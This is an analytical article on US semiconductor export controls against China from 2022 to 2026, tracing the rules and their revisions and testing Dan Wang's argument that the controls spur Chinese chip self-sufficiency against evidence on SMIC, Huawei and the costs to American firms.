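# Dan Wang on US semiconductor export controls against China

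## The chip controls and Dan Wang's work on them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced computer chips, the machines that make them, and the Americans who keep those machines running. Under these export controls, a seller needs a licence from the US Commerce Department before shipping certain goods, and the department refuses by default for the most sensitive ones. The main targets are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The department has changed the rules every year since 2022, mostly tightening them but sometimes loosening them, and American policymakers still argue about whether they work.

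Dan Wang watched most of this from inside China, living in Hong Kong, Beijing and then Shanghai while working as the technology analyst at Gavekal Dragonomics, an economic research firm, from 2017 to 2023. According to the Hoover Institution's *Dan Wang* profile, the job covered the American restrictions, their effect on leading companies, and China's growing ability in semiconductors, clean technology and advanced manufacturing. Wang then became a fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and later a research fellow in the Hoover Institution's History Lab at Stanford. Most readers know Wang from a long annual letter, essays in *Foreign Affairs* and elsewhere, and the 2025 book *Breakneck*, which describes China as run by engineers and America as run by lawyers. Since before October 2022, Wang has argued that the restrictions push Chinese firms to replace American technology, while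 acknowledging that they do harm.

### How companies make an advanced chip

An advanced chip starts as a design. Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia or AMD in the United States, or Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon in China, decide where to place billions of transistors and how to wire them together. They need electronic design automation software to do this, and three suppliers dominate that market: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which has a German parent but most of its staff in the United States.

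Most chip designers own no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. China's leading foundry is SMIC.

The foundry builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film, another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, and a third projects the circuit pattern onto it, a step called lithography. Other machines then etch the pattern into the film and check it for faults, and the foundry repeats the cycle dozens of times. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing a process node and names it in nanometres. A smaller number means a more advanced generation, though the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

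The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. ASML's older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which prints coarser lines. A foundry can partly overcome that limit through multi-patterning, which splits one dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn. TSMC made its early 7-nanometre chips this way, and SMIC has since done the same. Multi-patterning adds steps to the production of each chip, which creates more chances to spoil it.

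Lithography is the best-known bottleneck, but a foundry also depends on Applied Materials and Lam Research for other process tools and on KLA for inspection, all three American, and on Tokyo Electron in Japan. The dependence continues after the sale. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that American suppliers often keep staff at the factory to troubleshoot and repair. A government that can withdraw those people can make it harder for China to run machines it already owns.

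AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, because a processor sits idle while it waits for data. Manufacturers make this memory by stacking memory chips vertically, and they place the stack beside the processor. It moves about 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 25 gigabytes for conventional memory, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a later guide to the controls. Three firms shared the market in 2023: SK Hynix of South Korea with 53 percent, Samsung with 38 percent and the American company Micron with 9 percent.

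Each of these is a chokepoint, a product or tool that China needs and only its rivals or their allies can supply. Finished AI chips were also a chokepoint at the time of the first controls. Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, according to a Fubon Securities estimate cited by CSIS. This was partly because programmers had built their work on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and would have had to redo much of it to switch to other chips.

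### From Huawei to the October 2022 controls

The US government first restricted chip sales to individual buyers. In 2015 it stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. In May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to ship controlled goods to.

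The Huawei listing did not cover the chips that HiSilicon designed for Huawei and TSMC made in Taiwan, because they were not exported from the United States. In May 2020, and more broadly that August, the department closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods that foreigners make abroad with American software or equipment. Every advanced foundry uses American equipment, so TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei. In December 2020 the department listed SMIC as well.

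The October 2022 controls shifted US restrictions from named companies to China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, outlines the rules and gives their dates in its press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules have three main parts.

**Advanced chips.** From 21 October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send chips above a performance threshold, or computers containing them, to China. The bureau scored each chip by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The licence requirement applied only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This second test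 exempted powerful video game chips, which work alone, and covered the chips that data centres link together by the thousand. The same part of the rules covered goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and it extended American authority over foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

**Manufacturing equipment.** From 7 October, suppliers needed a licence to equip any factory in China that makes chips beyond these thresholds:

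- logic chips, which do the computing, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, if they use non-planar transistors (ones that rise above the silicon surface);
- DRAM, a computer's short-term working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less;
- NAND flash, its long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

The bureau applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese-owned factories, and promised to decide case by case for factories in China owned by foreign multinationals. It also required licences for items that would help China build its own chipmaking equipment.

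**US persons.** From 12 October, American citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a licence to support the development or production of chips at those advanced factories, even where the goods were not American. Earlier rules of this kind mostly applied only when the person knew that the work served a forbidden military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry makes this hard to know, so it required the licence even from people who cannot tell where the chips will end up.

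The parts of the controls are meant to work together. If China cannot buy Nvidia's chips, it can design its own, but foreign foundries are not allowed to make them. Making them at home requires foreign equipment, and building that equipment at home requires foreign components. CSIS described this design as "strangling with an intent to kill", which is an analyst's interpretation and far from the government's own language.

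### The stated purpose

Officially, the controls target weapons and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, and track its own citizens. The bureau said it meant to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or further develop AI and supercomputers "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests."

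Officials also gave a broader aim. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) reports that the bureau repeated the phrase at a public briefing on 13 October to explain the new rules. The United States had traditionally aimed only to keep China about two process nodes behind. Under the new policy, a Chinese advance in chipmaking was a problem no matter who used the chips.

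The two aims need to be judged separately, because controls could widen the American lead in AI and still leave China's army with all the chips it needs for missile simulations. A military needs far fewer chips than an AI industry does.

### Revisions from 2023 to 2026

The United States had acted alone in October 2022, but ASML and Tokyo Electron were under Dutch and Japanese jurisdiction. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions. The Dutch restrictions covered ASML's most advanced DUV machines, starting with the NXT:2000i.

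Nvidia kept selling to China legally by making chips that fell below the threshold. It sold the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data link slowed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, and then the H800, a similar variant of the newer H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced an update on 17 October 2023 that dropped the data-link test. The new rules covered any data-centre chip with a performance score of 4,800 or more, and chips scoring as little as 1,600 if they had enough performance per square millimetre. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told a defence forum that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the new threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

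The same package added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The law firm Hughes Hubbard writes in its summary, *U.S. Commerce Department’s Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*, that the package also extended the equipment controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. From November 2023, sellers of advanced chips also needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China.

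On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory from the HBM2E generation upward, which Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, to close a loophole that had let American firms supply Chinese factories from plants abroad as long as no US person took part, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. CSIS describes one case behind the new rules, in which SMIC had connected an advanced factory to an older, less restricted one with an overhead track that carried wafers between them, so that equipment for the older factory could serve the advanced one.

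US policy changed direction more than once in 2025. Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there, which stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip, in return for a 25 percent share.

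The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into regulation on 15 January 2026. The bureau replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on the government's measure of processing power and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The 2022 threshold was a score of 4,800, so exporters may now seek approval for chips with more than four times that processing power. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, sales to China must not delay orders from American customers, and total shipments of a model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to users in the United States.

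All these rules governed where a chip was. A Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in Singapore, for example, because the bureau had held since a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), traces that position and its reaffirmation in 2014. By November 2026 the practice had become a scandal. That month McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported for NPR on the new rule and on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling such access to Chinese firms.

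The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the change on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and the rule took effect on 19 November. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Exporters now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with "significant" computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. The bureau also began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-headquartered buyers.

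### What is in force in December 2026

The 2022 controls on equipment and US persons remain in force, as do the additions made in 2023 and 2024. The logic and NAND thresholds have not changed. For DRAM, the December 2024 rules replaced the 18-nanometre test with measures of cell size and density. The controls still bar the export of high-bandwidth memory as a separate product.

AI chips above the January 2026 ceiling face a presumption of denial, while H200-class chips get case-by-case review. Morrison Foerster do not list case-by-case review among the changes in the November rule. This review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance of 31 May 2026 that reminded sellers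 they need a licence for such customers, wherever those customers are. Data centres that rented significant computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Two much-discussed rules are not in force. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, took effect on 13 January 2025, with most compliance due that May, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. The Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule six weeks later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension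 to 10 January 2027.

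## How the controls push China to make its own chips

For years China's government wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the most successful companies mostly ignored it. A firm that sells phones or computers around the world needs the best components, and the best semiconductors were usually American. Huawei designed its own phone processor, but its phones otherwise contained about as much American hardware as an iPhone. Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers therefore missed out on the customers who could have taught them the most.

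Wang argues, most fully in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *China's Sputnik Moment?* (2021), that American restrictions ended this standoff. The Trump administration cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, and ZTE's operations collapsed. It did the same to Fujian Jinhua, then China's leading memory-chip maker, and in 2019 to Huawei. From then on, Chinese companies choosing American parts had to allow for the chance that Washington would stop deliveries. One firm told Wang in 2019 that US political actions had become as unpredictable as major earthquakes, with the same effects on supply chains. A somewhat worse domestic part could now be the safer purchase.

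So private firms began to want what Beijing wanted, for their own protection. Huawei gave orders, cash and technical help to small vendors that previously had no chance of selling to it. Wang compares Huawei's position to NASA's in the 1960s, when the agency bought early integrated circuits for their performance, whatever the price. Those orders helped create the American chip industry. Like NASA, Huawei was rich and had few alternatives, and its orders could give Chinese suppliers revenue and, just as important, practice.

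The flash-memory maker YMTC was working to replace its American suppliers before Washington restricted it. In May 2021 Nikkei Asia reported that more than 800 YMTC staff had been working on this full time for two years, according to CSIS's *Chip Race China Gives Huawei Steering Wheel*. The company formed partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. It also identified the foreign firms that supplied parts to the American toolmakers, and tried to buy from those firms directly.

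A company can drop American suppliers without switching to Chinese ones. Around the start of 2021, Wang told The Wire China, a business magazine, that leading Chinese firms were shifting their orders to European and other Asian vendors as well as domestic ones. When Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, they cut off some of these alternatives, which should have pushed more orders to Chinese toolmakers.

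### The forecast, from 2019 to October 2022

Wang made a version of this argument in the 2019 annual letter, three years before the October 2022 controls. Wang wrote that the United States was triggering a "Sputnik moment" in China, a reference to the Soviet satellite that frightened Americans into spending heavily on science in the late 1950s. American controls had shown how fragile China's technology was, and Wang expected them to keep disrupting Chinese firms in the medium term. Wang was optimistic about the long run, but admitted that this part of the case was "theoretical and a priori."

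Wang told The Wire China that the US government had removed "the political room" for China's leading companies to resist buying from domestic suppliers, so Beijing's next industrial plan mattered less than what private firms were now doing for themselves. But he also said that the move away from American suppliers was very slow and that not every business had the will for it.

Wang was much less cautious in the July 2021 essay, where he wrote that Chinese companies were pursuing self-sufficiency "with a vengeance." He predicted that in a decade, China would probably have advanced further under the export controls than it would have without them. He recommended that Washington keep its tougher reviews of Chinese investment and its prosecutions for stealing trade secrets, but roll back the most punitive restrictions on sales. He thought many private Chinese companies would stick with American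 technology if they had the chance.

On 11 October 2022, four days after the Commerce Department announced the new controls, Wang called them a fairly big blow on the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots (2022). Wang wanted to wait a few months before judging the damage, because companies adapt and Washington has plenty of clever lawyers who help them go on selling to China. Wang expected the rules to constrain American businesses and mostly strengthen China's position, "but only over the longer run."

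This forecast is weaker than the one from 2021. Wang dropped the ten-year date and acknowledged that people could define "success" and "longer-term" in different ways. He also added a condition, that China would work out how to make these products if progress at the frontier slowed down. These changes make the forecast easier to defend but much harder to test, since it would not be refuted if China still lagged in 2030.

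### What Wang added after the controls

*China's Hidden Tech Revolution* (Wang, February 2023) gave the incentive argument only a few sentences. Wang argued that Chinese firms used to avoid domestic technology, but were now working harder to build a domestic chip industry because Washington was stopping them from buying foreign alternatives. Most of the essay explained why they might succeed. Wang pointed to process knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by making things and can't easily write down. A cook with a fine kitchen and a perfect recipe may still ruin their first omelette. China's factories had given millions of workers this experience, much of it while working for foreign companies such as Apple.

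The idea was already in the 2019 letter, but it became central to Wang's argument in 2023. Wang also said in 2023 that the chip restrictions had jump-started Chinese investment in science and research, which goes beyond a change in purchasing. Wang no longer called for rolling back the controls, instead urging Washington to rebuild American manufacturing, and acknowledged that the new rules could throw Chinese firms into turmoil because China relied on Western tools.

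*Breakneck* brought the concept of process knowledge to a much larger readership in August 2025. A reviewer at the blog Programmable Mutter considered the concept the book's biggest lesson, ahead of anything about China or the United States. In the same month, Wang and Arthur Kroeber, the founder of Gavekal Dragonomics, published *The Real China Model* (2025) in *Foreign Affairs*. Drawing on several years of results, they judged the success of the controls "mixed at best."

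Wang and Kroeber distinguish weaker companies from capable ones. ZTE and Fujian Jinhua nearly collapsed when they lost American technology. Huawei was badly hurt, but it invested billions in replacing American chips and reported that its 2024 revenue had returned to its 2019 level. SMIC doubled its revenue after the United States sanctioned it in 2020 and learned to make 7-nanometre chips, which many observers had thought unlikely.

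The revenue figures are weaker evidence for Wang's argument than they seem. Huawei also sells phones and network equipment, so its total revenue is a poor measure of its progress in chips. SMIC's revenue doubled, but TSMC's also roughly doubled between 2020 and 2024, without the pressure of sanctions. SMIC also makes many older chips that the controls don't restrict. The 7-nanometre process is better evidence, since SMIC's customers could previously buy such chips from TSMC and would have had little reason to pay SMIC to learn to make them.

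At the end of the year, *2025 letter* (Wang, 2025) shifted the emphasis to the government. Wang writes that Beijing knows Chinese companies might lose access to American technology, so it is putting more money than ever into chipmakers and research universities. In 2021 he had treated private firms as the important actors and dismissed state money as mostly wasted. He had also presented the US restrictions mainly as an incentive for China to make its own chips. In the letter, he says the restrictions have left the chip sector expanding only "gingerly", and that chips are one of two fields where China remains well behind.

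### Is it easier to copy a chip than to invent one?

The incentive argument explains why Chinese firms would try to replace American technology. Wang predicts that they will succeed based on a second argument, that copying a technology is easier than inventing it. Chip technologies are "not magic," Wang said on Odd Lots. Micron's engineers had to find out whether their memory chip could work at all, and which of many approaches to pursue. Chinese engineers already know that at least one approach works, because Micron sells the chip. Wang calls their task an order of magnitude less difficult.

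History offers some support. When Britain restricted exports of its textile machinery in the eighteenth century, American firms got round this by hiring people who had memorised the designs, among them Samuel Slater. The Soviet Union did fall behind under Western controls during the Cold War. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, the body that coordinated those controls, attributes this to an economic system that couldn't absorb, spread or commercialise the technology it did get. Chinese firms can do this, and they are already building on technology that the United States has tried to deny them.

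This is in tension with Wang's own theory of process knowledge, though. If the most important part of a technology is the part nobody can write down, then having the finished chip helps less than the Micron example suggests. The chip proves that it is possible to get through hundreds of production steps with few errors, but it doesn't show how. Slater's case supports this, since he carried the knowledge across the Atlantic in his head. The October 2022 rule on US persons targeted people who carry knowledge this way. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes how Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had to pull their American staff out of Chinese facilities, particularly at SMIC, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT.

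Chinese firms do well when the science is mature and the difficulty lies in manufacturing, Wang said in Noahpinion's *Dan Wang, China specialist* (2023), an interview with the blogger Noah Smith. Making a battery takes around ten steps, and Chinese firms had learned in consumer electronics to hand work cleanly from one step to the next. They struggle when a product combines several sciences, as chips do with chemistry, electrical engineering and computer science. So China's success in solar panels and batteries doesn't tell us much about whether it can succeed with lithography machines. Losing foreign staff may even speed up learning by forcing Chinese engineers to maintain and adjust the tools themselves, but that is a guess.

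The copying argument is stronger if the leading firms slow down. Wang told Noahpinion that if firms such as TSMC and ASML stopped advancing, it would be "only a matter of time" before Chinese firms caught up. There was reason to expect this, because new factories had become enormously expensive and few products seemed to need the chips they would make. Wang told The Wire China that the iPhone was the biggest driver of demand for the most advanced chips, and that the world smartphone market had been shrinking for four years. Traffic lights and household appliances could run on older chips, which China could mostly make already.

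The frontier has slowed a little since then. TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018, at 5 in 2020, at 3 at the end of 2022 and at 2 in late 2025, so the wait for a new generation has grown from about two years to about three. That helps a follower somewhat, but to close the gap China still has to advance faster than TSMC, without the EUV machines that TSMC uses.

The prediction about demand has proved less accurate. AI companies turned out to want as many advanced chips as the foundries could make, and their money pays for the next factories. Wang's *2025 letter* describes an American economy that has bet heavily on AI. AI chips also depend on high-bandwidth memory and fast links between processors, so a Chinese firm that wants to catch up has to copy those as well as smaller transistors. Wang's reasoning still looks sound for the older chips in traffic lights, but the controls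 don't target those chips.

### Would Beijing have done it anyway?

Chinese leaders wanted their own chips long before the United States restricted chip exports to China. The government issued its first five-year plan in 1953 and launched a programme for advanced technologies, the 863 Program, in 1986. In 2006 it started 16 technology "megaprojects" and gave them $5 billion to $6 billion a year. It began large-scale direct support for the chip industry in 2014 and introduced Made in China 2025, a plan for ten high-technology industries, a year later. The plan set precise targets for market share and local production, according to *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. One advisory document set goals for Chinese chip production to reach between 49.10 and 75.13 percent of the size of the domestic market by 2030, and for Chinese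 industry to master EUV lithography by 2025.

All of this predates the ZTE ban, so a sceptic can say that Wang has the order of events backwards. Beijing had already chosen self-sufficiency and was paying for it, and Washington imposed controls partly because it had read the plans. Without the controls, China would have spent the money anyway and would have had better foreign tools to learn on.

Wang told most of this history in the 2021 essay, but the plans hadn't worked for chips. Beijing could order ministries and state-owned enterprises to buy inferior Chinese technology, and the result was a lot of floundering companies. It had much less success getting Huawei to buy it, and Huawei's orders were the ones that would have mattered. On this view, Chinese suppliers lacked good customers more than they lacked money, and the US government gave them those customers by making American firms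 unreliable suppliers.

The dates at YMTC fit this reply. The company began its campaign to remove American suppliers around the time of the Huawei listing in May 2019, four years after Made in China 2025 was launched. YMTC is state-backed, so it is poor evidence about private firms, but even a company close to the state seems to have waited for an American shock before treating the need to replace those suppliers as urgent.

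Wang's later work makes the reply harder to defend. In 2021 Wang predicted that, without the controls, Made in China 2025 would have played out "in the usual way," led by inefficient state enterprises. Four years later Wang and Kroeber called China "wildly successful" in the plan's aims, above all in electric vehicles and clean energy. No American export ban forced Chinese carmakers to use Chinese batteries. Wang told Noahpinion that carmakers and officials both bet on electric cars because Chinese firms couldn't beat Toyota or Volkswagen at petrol engines. Private and state interests can evidently align without US export controls.

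Chips may still be different from batteries, because a Chinese carmaker had little to lose by choosing a Chinese battery, while a Chinese phone maker that gave up Qualcomm's or TSMC's chips would have ended up with a worse phone. Private firms would therefore probably have taken longer to switch to Chinese chips. Wang can still make a narrower claim than he did in 2021: the controls sped up a change in purchasing that state plans had not yet brought about, though they might have eventually.

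Recent evidence shows that China is replacing foreign technology with its own, but the cause is less clear. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Chinese suppliers of chipmaking equipment are gaining market share, domestic production capacity is growing, and more buyers are adopting Chinese AI processors. CSIS concludes that the controls are inadvertently driving a more urgent and unified push for autonomy, which agrees with Wang's view. But Chinese suppliers would gain market share whether factories bought their etching machines because they couldn't get licences for American ones or because Beijing told them to. Market share also doesn't measure quality. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that the controls have increased China's domestic investment but significantly limited its access to the equipment it needs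 for next-generation chips.

State funding is an even worse guide. Wang and Kroeber estimate that the chip industry has received more than $100 billion in direct state support since 2014, which was well before the controls began. Some of the projects were frauds, and more than a dozen senior figures in the industry have gone to jail for corruption since 2022, including the head of the national chip fund.

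The united front of state and business that Wang described in 2021 also looks less voluntary in 2026. American Affairs reports that Huawei, with strong political backing, now shapes much of the domestic chip supply chain, and that other firms are wary of its growing dominance. SMIC has come under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing its existing foreign equipment to the limit. These companies may share the goal of self-sufficiency, but not all of them like how Beijing is pursuing it.

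Washington's decision to clear Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China nearly tested what Wang had said about private firms and American technology. Chinese companies could have gone back to an American supplier, but Beijing stopped them. According to the newsletter AI Central, Chinese customs agents received instructions to block the imports, and the government told firms to keep their Nvidia purchases to overseas operations. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Smuggling cases over the previous two years suggest that many Chinese buyers would have bought the chip.

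Wang was probably right that many private Chinese firms would still choose American chips if they could, so their interests were less aligned with Beijing's than the 2021 essay suggested. The controls may have given Chinese suppliers their first good customers, but the Chinese government is now keeping those customers from leaving, and loosening the American rules did not bring them back to American chips.

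## What the controls cost China and the United States

Wang has never claimed that Chinese chips are as good as American ones. If they were, Chinese companies would have less reason to want American chips. In 2023 he told Noahpinion that China was "at best 10 years behind" the leading edge in making logic chips, and further behind in lithography machines and chip design software. The same year, he told Foreign Policy that he didn't believe China's technological rise was inevitable. At the end of 2025, he still counted chips and aviation as the two fields in which China was substantially behind the West.

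The US government created only part of this gap. Wang points out that Chinese firms already struggled with products that combine several sciences. The iPhone is an example. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Wang's book *Breakneck*, Chinese manufacturers contributed 4 percent of the phone's value in 2007 and 25 percent in 2017. They make its acoustic parts, charging modules and battery packs, but the processor comes from Taiwan.

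SMIC was also behind before the United States restricted it. It began selling 14-nanometre chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC started making its comparable 16-nanometre ones. American toolmakers could mostly sell to SMIC during those years, and neither company needed EUV machines for that generation. The controls made this older weakness more damaging, because being unable to build lithography machines hurts a country much less when ASML is willing to sell them to it.

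### What Chinese companies lost

Huawei is the clearest case of damage from US restrictions, because it was already a first-rate chip designer. In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023), and TSMC made the chips for both. After Huawei lost TSMC as its manufacturer, its revenue fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. Part of that fall came from selling its Honor phone business and a server business, which it did to make its stockpile of chips last. In early 2023 Huawei hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, down from the 240 million it sold in 2019.

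Those losses came from the rules aimed at Huawei in 2019 and 2020. The damage after October 2022 seems to have been milder, or at least shorter. YMTC, which the United States added to the Entity List that December, gave up its plans for a 232-layer flash chip. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that YMTC was laying off 10 percent of its staff. SMIC warned in February 2023 that mass production at a new $7.6 billion plant might start one or two quarters late because it was struggling to get key equipment.

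By September 2023, though, YMTC was reportedly confident enough to restart advanced production. It had government subsidies, Dutch and Japanese machines, American machines it had bought earlier, and better Chinese suppliers. Wang was sensible to reserve judgement in October 2022. *Hard Then, Harder Now* collects news coverage from the time that described the controls as having "hobbled" the Chinese chip industry, but a delay of a quarter or two is much less severe than that.

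### How far behind is SMIC?

On 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei quietly released the Mate 60 Pro phone. *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress* (Hogan, 2023) reports that a teardown found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The discovery embarrassed Washington. CSIS reads the October 2022 controls as an attempt to push Chinese chipmakers back to technology older than 14 nanometres.

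The phone also provides a date for checking Wang's "10 years":

| Milestone | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or 16 nm production | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| First 7 nm chips | 2018 | July 2021 to July 2022 | 3 to 4 years |
| 7 nm phone processor | 2018 | August 2023 | 5 years |
| 5 nm production | 2020 | Pilot runs in 2026 | At least 6 years |

SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips were for mining cryptocurrency. Such chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense on-chip memory. Comparing phone processors is fairer and gives a lag of five years, half of Wang's figure.

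But Wang was comparing China with the leading edge, and TSMC was making 3-nanometre chips by 2023. On that reading, "10 years" means China would match TSMC's 2023 technology in about 2033 at the earliest, which nobody can check yet.

SMIC's progress since 2023 makes Wang's estimate look better. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a newer Huawei flagship processor. SMIC now packs transistors more densely, but its process is still 7-nanometre class, and the chip is significantly less efficient than its global peers. TSMC reached 7 nanometres eight years before the teardown.

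SMIC may soon move from 7 to 5 nanometres. Burn J. Lin, a former TSMC vice president, said in October 2023 that it should be able to reach 5 nanometres with the machines it had, and AI Central reports that it is running pilot production in 2026. Pilot production can run at costs and failure rates that would be too high for a factory, so this doesn't yet close the gap with TSMC. In volume production, SMIC is three generations behind, counting by TSMC's sequence of 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026) reports remarks made that January by Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security when it wrote the October 2022 controls. He said that China was "a couple of generations behind" and that the equipment controls were holding it back.

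Node names also don't show what each working chip costs. A foundry pays to process a whole wafer, so that cost depends heavily on the yield, the share of the wafer's chips that work. Industry sources told CSIS in 2023 that SMIC's 7-nanometre yield was roughly 50 percent. TSMC had reached 76 percent in 2017, also without EUV.

CSIS assumes a price of $10,000 for a wafer that holds 550 phone processors. At TSMC's yield of 76 percent, 418 of them work and each costs about $24. At SMIC's yield of 50 percent, 275 work and each costs about $36, which is about 50 percent more for a chip with the same node name. Larger chips have lower yields. If faults occur at random, a chip twice the size works only when both halves do, so a 50 percent yield drops to 25 percent.

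The Chinese government can afford to cover the difference. CSIS calculates that $4.2 billion a year would pay for 35,000 wafers a month, which was SMIC's planned 7-nanometre capacity. So a low yield won't keep Huawei out of the phone business, though it means SMIC needs more machines to make the same number of chips.

SMIC doesn't appear to be in financial trouble. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 percent of it from China. SMIC's co-chief executive said that demand for AI-related chips had beaten expectations, but the examples were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which foundries can mostly make with older processes. The results are therefore weak evidence about SMIC's progress with the most advanced processes.

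### What American companies lost

On Odd Lots in 2022, Wang noted that some American toolmakers had already moved production abroad so they could keep selling to China legally. This route remained useful until Washington closed it in December 2024, so American companies lost less at first than one would expect from the text of the rules.

American toolmakers still lost business to competitors in allied countries. China imported $2.9 billion of chipmaking machines in June and July 2022 and $5.0 billion in the same two months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. An industry source told CSIS that Japanese firms had been "gorging themselves on Chinese revenue" as American ones withdrew. Some of this buying was stockpiling ahead of the Dutch and Japanese controls. But where a Japanese machine replaced an American one, the controls cost the United States a sale and did China little harm.

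Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes "major collateral damage" to American toolmakers, which make up one of the few parts of the chip industry where US companies still do advanced manufacturing. CSIS worries that lower revenue will leave these companies with less money for research. Chip designers have lost sales too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025, when Washington stopped it from selling its H20 chip in China.

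In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues tried to estimate the total cost to American suppliers. They tracked the share prices and later accounts of suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. These suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell, and the economists found no evidence that they made up for the losses with new customers at home or in friendly countries. The $130 billion reflects what investors feared from export controls on Chinese companies in general, not the sales lost to the October 2022 controls.

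Estevez answers the business case by saying that American firms can sell elsewhere: "It's a big world out there." This argument is persuasive in Nvidia's case for now, because AI companies' demand for advanced chips exceeds what the foundries can make. It is less persuasive for toolmakers, which have far fewer possible customers.

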